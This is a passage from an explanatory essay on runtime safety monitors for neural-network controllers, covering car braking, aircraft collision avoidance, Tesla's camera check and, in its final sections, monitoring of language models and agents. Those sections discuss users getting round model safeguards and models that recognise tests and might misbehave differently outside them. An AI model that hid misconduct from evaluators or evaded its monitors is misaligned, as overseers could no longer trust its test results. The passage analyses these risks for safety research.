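where the symbol ∧ means "and". Engineers then *calibrate* each monitor, adjusting its probabilities until they match the observed frequencies. For this they need recorded runs in which they know whether the assumption held, but each monitor can have its own set of recordings. The formula determines how to combine the outputs. If the speed monitor gives 0.95 and the friction monitor 0.9, multiplying them gives a confidence of about 0.86 that the proof applies.

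In the simulations by Ruchkin and colleagues, an underpowered car has to climb a hill within 110 steps, and the hill is sometimes steeper than the verified model allows. An underwater vehicle has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline, and one of its fins jams in about a third of the runs. Predictions were scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination between safe and unsafe outcomes. For the car, the individual monitors scored 0.70 and 0.67, and their product scored 0.78. For the underwater vehicle, the monitors scored 0.80 and 0.66, and their product scored 0.82.

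One of their theorems concerns what happens when an assumption fails:

$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{assumptions broken}) \le e_1 + e_2 .$$

Here e₁ limits how often the real system stays safe while doing something that the model cannot reproduce, and e₂ limits how often it stays safe in a run that the model can reproduce but that breaks the assumptions. Their sum limits how often a broken assumption is harmless, and should not be mistaken for a miss rate. A small sum means an alarm about a broken assumption is usually worth heeding. In the simulations, 18 percent of the car's runs with broken assumptions were safe anyway, as were 6 percent of the underwater vehicle's.

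For missed detections, a different theorem is more useful. If the combined monitor never overstates the probability that the assumptions hold by more than e, it never overstates the probability of safety by more than e either. This is because the proof shows that the system is safe whenever the assumptions hold, so safety is at least as probable as the assumptions. This bound doesn't depend on e₁ or e₂. A third theorem limits the average error in both directions. If the combined monitor's average error about the assumptions is at most e₃, its average error about safety is at most e₁ + e₂ + e₃.

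Ruchkin and colleagues sorted the combined confidences into ten bands and compared each band with how often the system was actually safe. In the worst band, the product overstated safety by about 18 percentage points in both simulations. They then recalibrated the monitors to penalise overconfidence. This worked for the underwater vehicle, whose combined confidence then understated safety on average in every band. It hardly helped for the car, because one monitor became more conservative overall but less conservative when it reported a confidence of 90 percent or more. A detector that accepts only high-confidence inputs would rely on those reports.

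An error of 18 points is far too large to support a miss rate of 10⁻⁴. Ruchkin and colleagues themselves suggest that confidence monitoring might serve as an early warning rather than as the final check on safety.

Multiplying the outputs is also valid only if the assumptions hold or fail independently, given the combined confidence. Ruchkin and colleagues found this approximately true in their simulations, but warn that the result may not be conservative when assumptions share a cause of failure. Suppose the proof needs only one of two friction sensors to work, and each works with probability 0.9. If they fail independently, at least one works with probability 0.99. If they fail only together, because both look through the same dirty windscreen, that probability is 0.9, and the calculation has understated the chance of failure tenfold. If the proof needs both sensors, the shared cause makes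 the calculation pessimistic instead, because both work with probability 0.9 but the product is 0.81.

### Whether a miss rate survives a new network

The case for separate testing depends on the detector's record staying valid when the network changes. Terrosi and colleagues found that their simulated monitor became less effective as the controller improved, and they call the hope of assessing the two separately "illusory".

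Separate sensors don't prevent this. In their simulation, the monitor had a laser sensor that the controller did not use, as good engineering practice recommends. The simulation also excluded accidents caused by false alarms, because they replayed recorded drives and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. They point out that on a real road, a controller might learn bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely but that make the monitor brake hard in traffic.

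An envelope detector is easier to test on its own than a collision monitor, because hazards in traffic come largely from the controller's own driving, while ice is on the road whatever the network does. Retraining the braking network doesn't change how often the friction estimator misclassifies ice as dry asphalt. It can change where and how fast the car drives, and therefore which inputs the detector receives, but that effect is smaller.

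Dependence returns when engineers go from misses to crashes. The earlier example had 1,000 slippery journeys in a million, a network that crashes on 100 of them, and a detector that misses 100. It left about 10 crashes because it took the two sets of 100 to be unrelated. If the detector misses exactly the roads on which the network crashes, all 100 crashes remain. Engineers who can't rule this out still have a safe way to use the miss rate, which is to count every miss as a crash:

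$$P(\text{crash outside } V \text{ with the network in control}) \le p \times m .$$

Here p is again the share of journeys that leave V. This bound holds however closely the network's failures and the detector's misses are linked, and it assumes nothing about the network's performance outside V. But the argument then depends entirely on m, so the test conditions must match the real ones even more closely.

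In the runway study, one monitor failed along with its network. On unaltered images, the monitor that reads the network's internal values caught about 20 percent of the network's errors. Under the heaviest random noise, the network's error rate rose from 20 to 82 percent, and the monitor caught only about 6 percent of those errors. Dario and colleagues explain that such monitors depend on the network they supervise and so are sensitive to whatever disturbs it. The appearance monitor, which doesn't use the network, rejected every image at that noise level.

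Engineers often accept a milder form of this dependence. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes a learned monitor that takes the same inputs from the environment as the component it checks and predicts the risk in that component's output. Such a monitor needs no extra sensor, but corrupted inputs reach both the monitor and the component. In Littlewood and Rushby's reliability model, failures from this shared cause belong in the term M₁, which a better detector does not reduce.

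### Tesla's camera check

A US investigation concerns a detector of this type in millions of cars. Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), requires human supervision and uses only cameras to monitor the road. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a *degradation detection system*, which is supposed to detect when the cameras are impaired, for example by glare or dust, and warn the driver, who is then the fallback.

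The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. It alleges that the detection system fails to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately, but this defect has not been established. FSD has no proved region, so its detection system is not an envelope detector in the strict sense, and any failures are not evidence about a proof. But, like an envelope detector, it is meant to recognise conditions in which the main system should no longer be trusted.

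By March 2026 the investigation covered nine crashes, with one death and one injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, where FSD either did not detect the problem or warned the driver too late. In each of these additional crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

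Those last crashes are what one would expect if the same bad images caused both the driving software and the check on it to fail, but the agency has not published enough to confirm this. A detector could fail to warn for other reasons, such as a threshold set too high to avoid nuisance alerts. Still, when cameras are the only sensors for the road ahead, there is no other sensor data the check can use to detect errors in the images.

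Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. Nine crashes are enough to raise a concern about the detector, but nobody can calculate from them how often the original or updated system would miss degraded states. The agency selected these cases because they ended in crashes, so they exclude drives on which a timely alert prevented one. The count may also be too low, because Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that the agency believes could have led to under-reporting.

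On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026), citing Reuters, describes this stage as a requirement before a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million. In its opening summary, NHTSA extends its concern to the detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated" and adds six more recent incidents.

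The agency then asked for the figures that a separate test of the detector would produce. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July 2026, requests the numbers of true and false alarms and of correct and missed detections for two versions of the detection software, along with each version's thresholds. It also asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust the training and test data contain. Without those counts, the miss rate could be low simply because the test set contained few of the conditions in which the cars crashed.

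In the letter, the agency also requires Tesla to state how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, and how long after that it alerts the driver. These delays reduce the time the driver has to react, but a test that ignored timing would give a miss rate of zero to a detector that recognised every patch of dust one second before impact. The agency also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and what trade-offs Tesla observed when it reduced false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility.

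Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. As of early December 2026, NHTSA did not appear to have closed the investigation, announced a recall or published a final finding.

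## Whether completeness can be proved when the region is written down

Tests can show only that a detector rarely misses an input outside V. A proof can show that it never does, if engineers have an exact description of V and the detector doesn't have to learn the boundary from examples. The value of such a proof depends on how much of the original assumption it removes.

When V is a short list of inequalities, as in the braking example, the proof is almost trivial, because the detector checks the same conditions that define V. The only difficulty is that computers round most decimal fractions. The usual 64-bit version of 0.7, for example, is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ too small, so a detector that compares its input with this number can accept a value just below the limit. This makes no difference to the car, but a strict proof that A lies inside V would fail. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016)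 avoids the problem by having the program keep a lower and an upper bound for each number and accept an input only if the comparison holds for every value between the bounds.

When the possible inputs form a finite list, engineers can run the network on every input and record where it goes wrong, so they don't need a verifier.

### A network checked at every grid point

Christensen and colleagues did this for ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. Even a reduced version of its advisory table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight management computer has 512 MB. Their *Safety Net* replaces the table with neural networks and a list of the networks' mistakes.

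They worked with two simplified open-source systems, HCAS, which advises pilots to turn, and VCAS, which advises them to climb or descend. The method has four steps:

1. Allow each input quantity, such as the distance to the other aircraft, only a fixed set of values. The combinations form a grid.
2. Train networks to give the table's advice at every grid point. There is no separate test set, because the networks only have to memorise a known table.
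3. Run the networks on every grid point and store each point where the advice is wrong, together with the right advice.
4. In flight, round the current situation to the nearest grid point and look for it in the stored list. Use the network only if the point isn't there.

Here V is the set of grid points where the network agrees with the table. The detector accepts exactly the points that are not in the stored list, so the accepted set A equals V, and there are no missed detections or false alarms. The fallback is the table's advice.

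| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Points in the stored list (approximate) | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Size of networks and list together | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

A worse network makes the list longer but doesn't make the advice less accurate. In VCAS, the list takes up 99.4 percent of the memory. The lookup is also fast enough, since the whole calculation took less than 50 microseconds on average on a workstation processor, and ACAS X updates its advice about once a second.

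For inputs on the grid, the regress ends with trusting the code that searches the list and the computer that runs it. Engineers have to trust software and hardware like this in any aircraft computer, with or without a neural network. They should also repeat the check on the aircraft's own hardware, because slightly different rounding could change the advice where two options have almost equal scores.

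The result depends on having few enough inputs to check them all. At this size, the network is barely needed. A plain array with one byte of advice for each grid point would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the Safety Nets take now. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact list would reduce the VCAS version to about 20 MiB. Compression matters more for the full standards. A similarly fine grid for ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points in each subsystem, compared with 53,792 in each HCAS subsystem. Christensen and colleagues therefore present their sizes as a demonstration of the method, not an estimate for a certified system.

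### Between the grid points

A real aircraft is almost never exactly at a grid point, but the guarantee covers only the advice for the nearest one. Christensen and colleagues leave the space between the points to future work.

The gaps between grid points can be large. HCAS divides the direction to the other aircraft into steps of 9 degrees, so rounding can change it by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 9,000 feet, this shifts the other aircraft's position sideways by about 700 feet. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019), which introduced the two open-source systems, defines a near mid-air collision as two aircraft being less than 500 feet apart horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The rounded advice may still be good, since advice often stays the same over a wide area, but checking the grid points doesn't prove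 that.

The older design divides the inputs into boxes. It does cover the space between the points, because each proof holds throughout its box. Damour and colleagues introduced it in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021). They ran a fast approximate verifier first, then two slower, exact ones on the boxes where its result was inconclusive.

In this design V is a union of boxes, and the detector only has to compare the inputs with the edges of the boxes. Completeness is as easy to prove as it is for the grid, and it holds for a continuous range of inputs. This required a much narrower problem. The verification covered 304,000 boxes in three dimensions, with both aircraft at fixed speeds and the time to closest approach set to zero. The newer version covers all eight of HCAS's time values and adds the vertical system, but only at separate points.

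Both versions fix the speeds of the two aircraft in the horizontal system. HCAS assumes that each flies at 200 feet per second (about 118 knots), while the standard for the real system covers 0 to 600 knots. Speed isn't an input to the HCAS networks, so an aircraft at 400 knots gets the same advice as one at 118. The detector can't reject the faster aircraft because it doesn't receive speed either. A detector can therefore be complete for its inputs and still miss cases where a condition the proof depends on no longer holds. Engineers would need a separate check on speed to catch this one.

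### Whether the table is right

A Safety Net guarantees agreement with the table, so it exactly reproduces any bad advice the table contains.

Julian and Kochenderfer describe how such a table is made. A program scores every possible piece of advice at every grid point, using a model of how aircraft move to work out what might happen next. In the vertical system, the other aircraft's vertical acceleration is zero with probability 0.5 and takes either of two extreme values, an eighth of gravity up or down, with probability 0.25 each. The scores penalise near collisions, unnecessary alerts and changes of advice. The advice with the highest score is therefore the best compromise under that model, but real pilots may fly differently.

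Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked out mathematically when the advice of ACAS X is safe under a precise set of assumptions, and compared the result with the version then in development. They report cases where the system's advice conflicts with their safety theorem. A Safety Net built from that version's table would have given the same advice in those cases, and the check at every grid point would have counted it as correct.

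One can avoid relying on the table by proving that the encounter itself is safe. Julian and Kochenderfer compute all the ways an encounter could unfold if the pilot follows the network's advice and both aircraft stay within given limits on acceleration or turning. If none of them leads to a near collision, the network is safe even where it differs from the table. Their vertical networks matched the table only 94.9 percent of the time, but they could still prove the system safe for an intruder in level flight. When they loosened the limits enough, unsafe encounters became possible. The proof therefore applies to real aircraft only if they stay within the limits it assumes.

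### Deriving the monitor from the proof

During use, a monitor can also check the limits on how a vehicle moves. Mitsch and Platzer designed ModelPlex to do this. It derives its checks from a model of the controller and its surroundings that engineers have already proved safe.

Their running example is a water tank that must not overflow. The level is x, the maximum is m, and the controller can change the flow f at least once every ε seconds. The controller in the model limits the flow in advance, to at most (m − x)/ε, because a monitor that raised the alarm only when x exceeded m would be too late to prevent an overflow. If a 100-litre tank contains 99.6 litres and the controller acts every second, it may let in at most 0.4 litres per second.

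To derive the monitor, a theorem prover starts from the statement that the model could have moved from the previous measured state to the present one. It simplifies the statement as far as it can. The conditions that remain depend on the actual measurements, so nobody can settle them in advance, and they become the runtime check. For the tank, with a plus sign for the present values and t⁺ for the time since the last control decision, the check is

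$$-1 \le f^+ \le \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon}, \qquad x^+ = x + f^+ t^+, \qquad x \ge 0,\quad x^+ \ge 0, \qquad 0 \le t^+ \le \varepsilon .$$

The first condition limits the flow. The equation requires the water to have risen by the amount the flow predicts, so a leak or a stuck valve would violate it. The other conditions require that the level was never negative and that the controller acted on time.

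The safety theorem follows by induction. The tank starts in a safe state. Each pair of measurements that passes the check is a step the model could have taken, so the whole sequence is one the model could have produced. The model can reach only safe states, so the present state is safe. The monitor is therefore provably complete for anything the model describes.

The program that runs the monitor can also be proved correct. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) used three theorem provers to carry the guarantee from the model down to the executable code, and tested the result on ordinary robot hardware. This addresses most of the software concerns that Scott and colleagues listed for their compiler. According to Bohrer and colleagues, safety then depends on how accurately the model represents the physical environment.

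ModelPlex checks part of that too, but it can detect a deviation only after it has had an effect. If a valve sticks open and lets in 0.9 litres per second instead of 0.4, the next measurement is 100.5 litres, and the tank has already overflowed. Mitsch and Platzer add a monitor that looks one step ahead and allows for a stated deviation. If the real flow can exceed the commanded flow by up to 0.1 litres per second, the controller may command at most 0.3. The stuck valve deviates by more than this allowance. They write that without some limit on how far reality can depart from the model, "safety guarantees are impossible". ModelPlex therefore relies on an assumed bound on the model's error instead of assuming that the model is exact.

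### Checking only the near future

For some systems nobody can finish the proof in advance. The method in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, by Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, builds a small part of the proof at every step instead.

A *certificate* here is a function B that assigns a number to every state of the system. B must be zero or more at every starting state and negative at every unsafe state, and it must never change from non-negative to negative as the system moves. If B meets these conditions, a system that begins at a starting state can never reach an unsafe one. Developers often train a neural network to act as B and then have to prove that the network meets the conditions.

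In a test with one satellite approaching another in orbit, the proof for a certificate network with 2 layers of 8 neurons took 50 seconds. For a network with 8 layers of 16 neurons, the verifier had not finished after two hours. Most of this work is unnecessary for any one flight, because the satellite visits only a tiny fraction of the possible states. The runtime monitor therefore computes and checks only a region containing every state the satellite could reach within a set time, called the horizon. If it finds a violation there, it triggers a fail-safe response.

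The monitor's guarantee holds only if the computed region contains the satellite's path, the verifier is right about that region, and each check finishes before the next one is due. The satellite's control interval was 0.1 seconds, and checks took less than 16 milliseconds on average, even when the monitor looked 20 seconds ahead. But every check must finish in time, and Henzinger and colleagues warn that checks can take longer near the edge of the certified region.

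The horizon also has to be long enough for the fail-safe response to work. With the 8-layer certificate, the monitor found a violation in 5 of 323 simulated approaches when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and in 164 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. Even a faulty certificate can be good enough for a short stretch of flight. But if the satellite is close to leaving the safe region when the monitor detects a violation, the fail-safe response may come too late.

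To compute where the satellite could go, the monitor needs the satellite's equations of motion and limits on thruster force, but no information about how the controller works. The computation also relies on the measured position and velocity being correct. If a thruster exceeds its force limit, or the measured position is wrong, the satellite may be outside the region that the monitor has just verified.

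### When the sensor is slightly wrong

*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends ModelPlex to sensors with errors, assuming that each reading is within a known distance Δ of the true value. This bound is much like the margin for the friction estimator. The proof has to show that the controller is safe for every possible true value within Δ of the reading, so the monitor only has to find one possible true value within Δ of each reading that would make the readings consistent with the model.

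A monitor that compares only two readings at a time can miss a slow drift. Suppose a quantity is constant and a correct reading is within Δ = 0.1 of its true value. Two correct readings can then differ by up to 0.2. The readings 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 pass, because each differs from the one before by only 0.15. But the first and third differ by 0.30, so at least one of them must be wrong. Mitsch and Platzer solve this with a monitor that tracks which true values are consistent with all the readings so far.

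A constant error is harder to detect. If a sensor always reads 0.3 too high, its readings are consistent with each other, so even a monitor that keeps a history accepts them. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes "non-faulty sensors", meaning sensors that stay within Δ. In a footnote, the researchers leave fault detection and outlier correction to *sensor fusion* (combining several sensors), which then needs its own evidence.

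A car's motion can sometimes reveal a constant error in the friction estimate. Suppose the braking car is travelling at 30 m/s on a road with friction of 0.4, but the estimator reports 0.75. The network waits until the obstacle is 66 metres away, as it could on a road with friction of 0.7, and then brakes as hard as it can. After half a second, the car is about 1.5 m/s faster than a model with friction of 0.7 allows. If the speed readings are accurate to within 0.5 m/s, measurement error can't explain the difference, so a monitor like ModelPlex would raise an alarm.

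The alarm comes too late to help, because the car is already braking as hard as the road permits and still hits the obstacle at about 20 m/s (70 km/h). A monitor can block a bad command before it reaches the brakes, but it can't recover the half second already spent driving on ice. A car that tested its brakes lightly every few seconds could measure the friction earlier, but only for the stretch of road it had just crossed.

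### A monitor that doesn't trust the camera

Păsăreanu and colleagues found a case where a monitor needs neither the true state nor accurate estimates of it. In their 2023 study, a taxiing aircraft has to stay within 8 metres of the taxiway's centre line and within 35 degrees of its direction. A simple controller steers the aircraft left, right or straight ahead according to a vision network's estimates. The monitor receives only those estimates, and its proof holds however wrong they are.

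The monitor can do this because it has the aircraft's starting position and a model of how the aircraft responds to steering. In the simplest version of the model, the taxiway has a left, a centre and a right section. Suppose the aircraft is in the centre and heading straight, but the network wrongly reports that it is on the left, so the controller steers right. The monitor calculates that this command takes an aircraft from the centre into the right-hand section, heading right. If the next estimate would make the controller go straight on or turn right again, the aircraft would leave the taxiway, so the monitor stops the operation without having to identify which estimate was wrong.

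In effect, the monitor works out the position from the starting point and the commands. This replaces the unproved assumption about the vision network with the assumptions that the aircraft starts in the centre and that the model of its movement is right. In the model, a given steering command always has the same effect, so the model leaves out a gust of wind or a slippery patch that pushes the aircraft further than expected.

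This caution makes false alarms hard to avoid. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured the vision network's errors on 11,108 images and used them to calculate how often the monitor would intervene. They report that when the aircraft was in the left-hand section, the network placed it in the centre 68 percent of the time. As the run gets longer, the probability that the monitor has stopped the aircraft approaches 1, though more slowly for a more accurate network. A less accurate network therefore makes the system less useful, although the proof of safety holds whatever the network's accuracy.

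The braking car can't use the same method. A monitor can calculate an aircraft's position on the taxiway from a known start because that position depends largely on the aircraft's own movements, but friction depends on the weather and the road surface. A car that starts on a dry road and brakes correctly all day can still reach ice around the next bend, and a monitor can't predict the ice from the car's earlier commands.

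### Where the remaining gap lies

Engineers can choose which statement depends on the unproved assumption. If they define V by the measured speed and the estimated friction, they can prove the detector complete without assuming anything about sensors. But the theorem about the network then establishes only that it brakes early enough for a road with the estimated friction, and they still have to show that the road's actual friction is at least that high.

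Defining V by the actual speed and friction, as in the original example, lets the theorem establish that the car really stops, but it makes the sensor's accuracy part of the completeness claim. Under either definition, somebody has to defend the same statement about the estimator and the road. The Safety Nets use the first option. Their guarantee concerns the numbers that reach the program, including the other aircraft's position as its own transmitter reports it. If the transmitter sends a wrong position, the Safety Net's advice is right for the reported position but may be wrong for the actual one.

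When V is explicit, a proof can remove the doubt about whether the detector applies the boundary correctly, but the doubt about fidelity remains. With the invented figures used earlier for Littlewood and Rushby's reliability model, a flawless completeness proof would remove only about 5 percent of the dangerous failures, even if errors in the friction estimate were independent of the network's failures. The proof removes a larger share of the doubt for a limit on speed, because the car measures speed almost directly.

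## Whether the replies hold for general-purpose AI models

Speed, friction and the position of another aircraft can be measured, so engineers can define a verified region for them with a short list of limits. A *large language model* takes text instead. It splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. People use the same model to draft contracts, write software and ask about medicines. Developers can also turn it into an *agent* by giving it tools to act with, such as ones that run programs or make payments.

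A general-purpose model's possible inputs form a finite list, as they did for the collision-avoidance networks that Christensen and colleagues checked at every grid point. But their larger system had 36.5 million grid points, while even a 20-token prompt drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10⁹⁴ forms. Nobody can run a model on all of them, so any verified region has to come from a proof.

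### How much of a language model anyone can verify

Researchers compare the best verifiers in a yearly competition. In a typical problem, a tool must prove that a network still recognises an image of a handwritten digit when every pixel may change slightly. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. The tools ran on machines with at most one graphics processor, and the time limits for the problems in a benchmark could total at most six hours. The winning tool can process transformers, the kind of network behind language models, but its bounds may be too loose to prove anything useful about a large one.

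*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) gives an idea of the current scale of certification for language models. It certifies single attention heads of GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 heads. An attention head determines how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes the current one. Ataei bounds how far a head's output can move in a chosen direction when the numbers it receives change slightly.

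If the current token stays fixed, an algorithm can compute the exact worst case efficiently. An exact answer is also possible when the only changes are substitutions from a stated list of tokens. If the current token varies too, and every number can move within its own interval, the problem is NP-hard even for two tokens, so no known method solves every case efficiently. The error in Ataei's approximate bound shrinks with the square of the size of the change, and the bound is typically four to twenty times tighter than standard bound propagation.

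These results cover one component at a time, and most of them concern small changes to internal numbers rather than rewordings of a prompt. The property they verify is also far from what a developer would like to prove, such as "the answer does no harm", which has no generally accepted formal definition. A language model therefore lacks both a large verified region and a suitable property to verify there.

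Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion weights is far too large for verification tools. Hatfield-Dodds adds that proofs that treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact are irrelevant to the real model. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that many verifiers implicitly assume exact arithmetic, and that results very close to a limit can depend on the software that runs the network. "Irrelevant" seems too strong for a result well within the limit, but engineers would have to show that its distance from the limit exceeds the rounding error.

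### Simple detectors and cautious ones

A detector for such small regions could simply store the verified prompts with their permitted substitutions and accept a new prompt only if it matches one of them. Reviewers could trust this program as much as the two comparisons in the braking detector, but it would reject almost every request.

Suppose engineers had somehow verified a whole model on the neighbourhoods of a million 20-token prompts, where each neighbourhood allows ten tokens at each position. Each neighbourhood would contain 10²⁰ prompts, so all of them together would cover at most 10²⁶, or one in 10⁶⁸ of the possible prompts of that length. This fraction exaggerates the problem, because most possible prompts are gibberish and people often ask the same things. But if a service's customers only asked questions from a fixed list, it could store approved answers and would not need the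 model.

A detector that accepts ordinary requests has to generalise beyond a list. Since nobody can write a rule that separates safe requests from unsafe ones, developers usually turn to another learned model. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models before their release, developers typically have one highly capable agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning it writes down while planning. Such a monitor judges behaviour, not whether an input lies inside V, but it is also meant to stop the system when nobody can vouch for it.

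The reply from simplicity does not apply to this monitor, because the monitor has at least one known miss and so cannot be perfect. Bensalem and colleagues think any machine-learned model for a real-world task is unlikely to count even as possibly perfect, because its failures are too easy to find.

The reply from caution works better for general-purpose models than for cars in one respect, because refusing often does little harm. A chatbot that declines to answer leaves the user roughly where they were, whereas a car that brakes on a motorway puts its passengers at risk, so a developer can tolerate far more false alarms in a chatbot. But if the detector rejects nearly every request, people will stop using the model, or the developer will loosen the detector until it is no longer complete.

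Refusing can also do harm in the middle of a task. An agent that stops while moving a company's records to a new database may leave some customers in neither the old system nor the new one. The fallback then has to finish the move or undo it, and engineers need a separate argument that it can.

### Users who search for misses and models that recognise tests

Some users search for weaknesses in a model's safeguards, which ice doesn't do to a friction estimator. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that users got round ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. Safeguards have since improved. The UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) reports that the time expert testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose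 from minutes to several hours between model generations. The testers still found some way round the safeguards of every system they tested.

This changes what a measured miss rate means. If a detector misses one bad input in 10,000, someone who sends 30,000 bad inputs of the same kind has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one through. A rate that would be excellent for an ice detector may therefore offer little protection against a persistent attacker.

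A simple detector protects better against attackers than a learned monitor does. If an attacker can always find a prompt that makes the model misbehave, then p_A, the probability that the model fails, is 1 in Littlewood and Rushby's bound for two channels. The probability that the system fails is then at most p_B, the probability that the detector is imperfect. This can be small for a short, verified program, but it is 1 for a learned monitor with known misses, so the bound gives no guarantee.

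The model may also detect that it is being tested. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testers would struggle to rule out the possibility that a system detects features unique to the test inputs and uses them to subvert the evaluation. In that case, good test results might not carry over to ordinary use.

Suppose developers run 10,000 trials and observe no misconduct, but the model shows signs of suspecting a test in 96 percent of them. If all the trials are representative, the developers can be 95 percent confident that the rate of misconduct is below about 0.03 percent. If only the 400 trials in which the model showed no suspicion are representative, the limit rises to about 0.75 percent, 25 times as high. Even those 400 trials might not be representative, because a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

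A model's ability to recognise tests affects only some detectors. A detector that checks prompts against a stored list gives the same result whether or not the model recognises a test. But a monitor that reviews behaviour can only be tested on misconduct that occurs or that testers stage. If the model misbehaves differently outside tests, the monitor's measured miss rate may not apply there. AISI reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

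### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that tests alone can't justify high confidence in advanced AI. They propose a family of designs called *guaranteed safe AI*, which have three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
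- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

A verifier can avoid the problem of the network's size by checking each plan before anyone carries it out, because nobody then has to analyse the billions of weights that produced the plan. The proof then depends on whether the world model is right about the situation in which the plan will run.

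Hatfield-Dodds responds with a version of the regress argument: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't establish a world model's safety, because errors can also enter through observations, memory or the execution of a plan.

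*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the 2024 paper, argues that a world model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be right even if it can't predict the exact temperature. This is the same idea as the safety margin for the friction estimator. The co-author also recommends a monitor that compares events with the model's predictions and switches to a more conservative policy when they differ. That monitor is in effect an envelope detector for the world model, so this part of the reply relies on the kind of component that the regress argument is directed against.

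The two sides disagree most concretely about biology. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that machines that make DNA should require a proof that each sequence is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The co-author answers that a narrower check could test only whether any protein encoded by a virus could help the virus enter a human cell, and could accept false alarms, such as rejecting some useful gene therapies. Even this check would require a reliable model of how the proteins interact, which the co-author admits is beyond current capabilities.

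The computer scientist Tom Dietterich also objects that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because that would require perfect knowledge of one's own uncertainty. The co-author responds by specifying less. In one design, the verifier only has to show that a simple backup controller could still return the system to safety if it took over within the next two steps. This works for a power grid with a known set of safe states and a competent backup. The co-author concedes that guaranteed safe AI is not a promising way to build safe chatbots, since natural language is too open to specify. The co-author instead recommends it for areas where the science is solid, such as power grids and supply chains.

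Dalrymple directed Safeguarded AI, a British research programme to build such systems. In November 2025 the programme cancelled a planned phase of specialised machine-learning research. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), published by ARIA, the government agency that funds the programme, explains that general models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the required abilities anyway. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. AI would write such software together with a proof, and a small trusted kernel would check the proof.

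The programme had also hoped to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". By May 2026, its director, Ammann, considered a timely international consensus on this less likely. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann describes a new focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. These changes reflect the speed of AI progress and the prospects for international agreement, so they aren't evidence that gatekeepers fail technically. Ammann also writes that as proofs multiply, trust concentrates in the specifications and their surrounding assumptions, which people must then audit carefully. Ammann thus accepts the factual part of the regress argument, but considers this shift in trust useful because people can inspect a specification more easily than a network.

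### Checking each step an agent takes

*AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, November 2026) narrows the task further. It treats AI agents as "opaque proposers" whose reasoning nobody needs to understand. An agent can propose any change to a shared state, such as an account balance or a document, but the change takes effect only if it passes a gate. A joint change passes only if every party agrees, a human or other supervisor has signed that exact result, and the result satisfies a fixed safety rule. If an agent has permission to act alone, its change only has to satisfy the rule.

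If the state satisfies the rule at the start, it always will, whatever the agents propose. The proof uses the same kind of induction as for the water tank and doesn't depend on the agents' size or training. Gopinath checked the mathematics in Lean and suggests that networks of Lean checkers could one day verify such steps while agents work.

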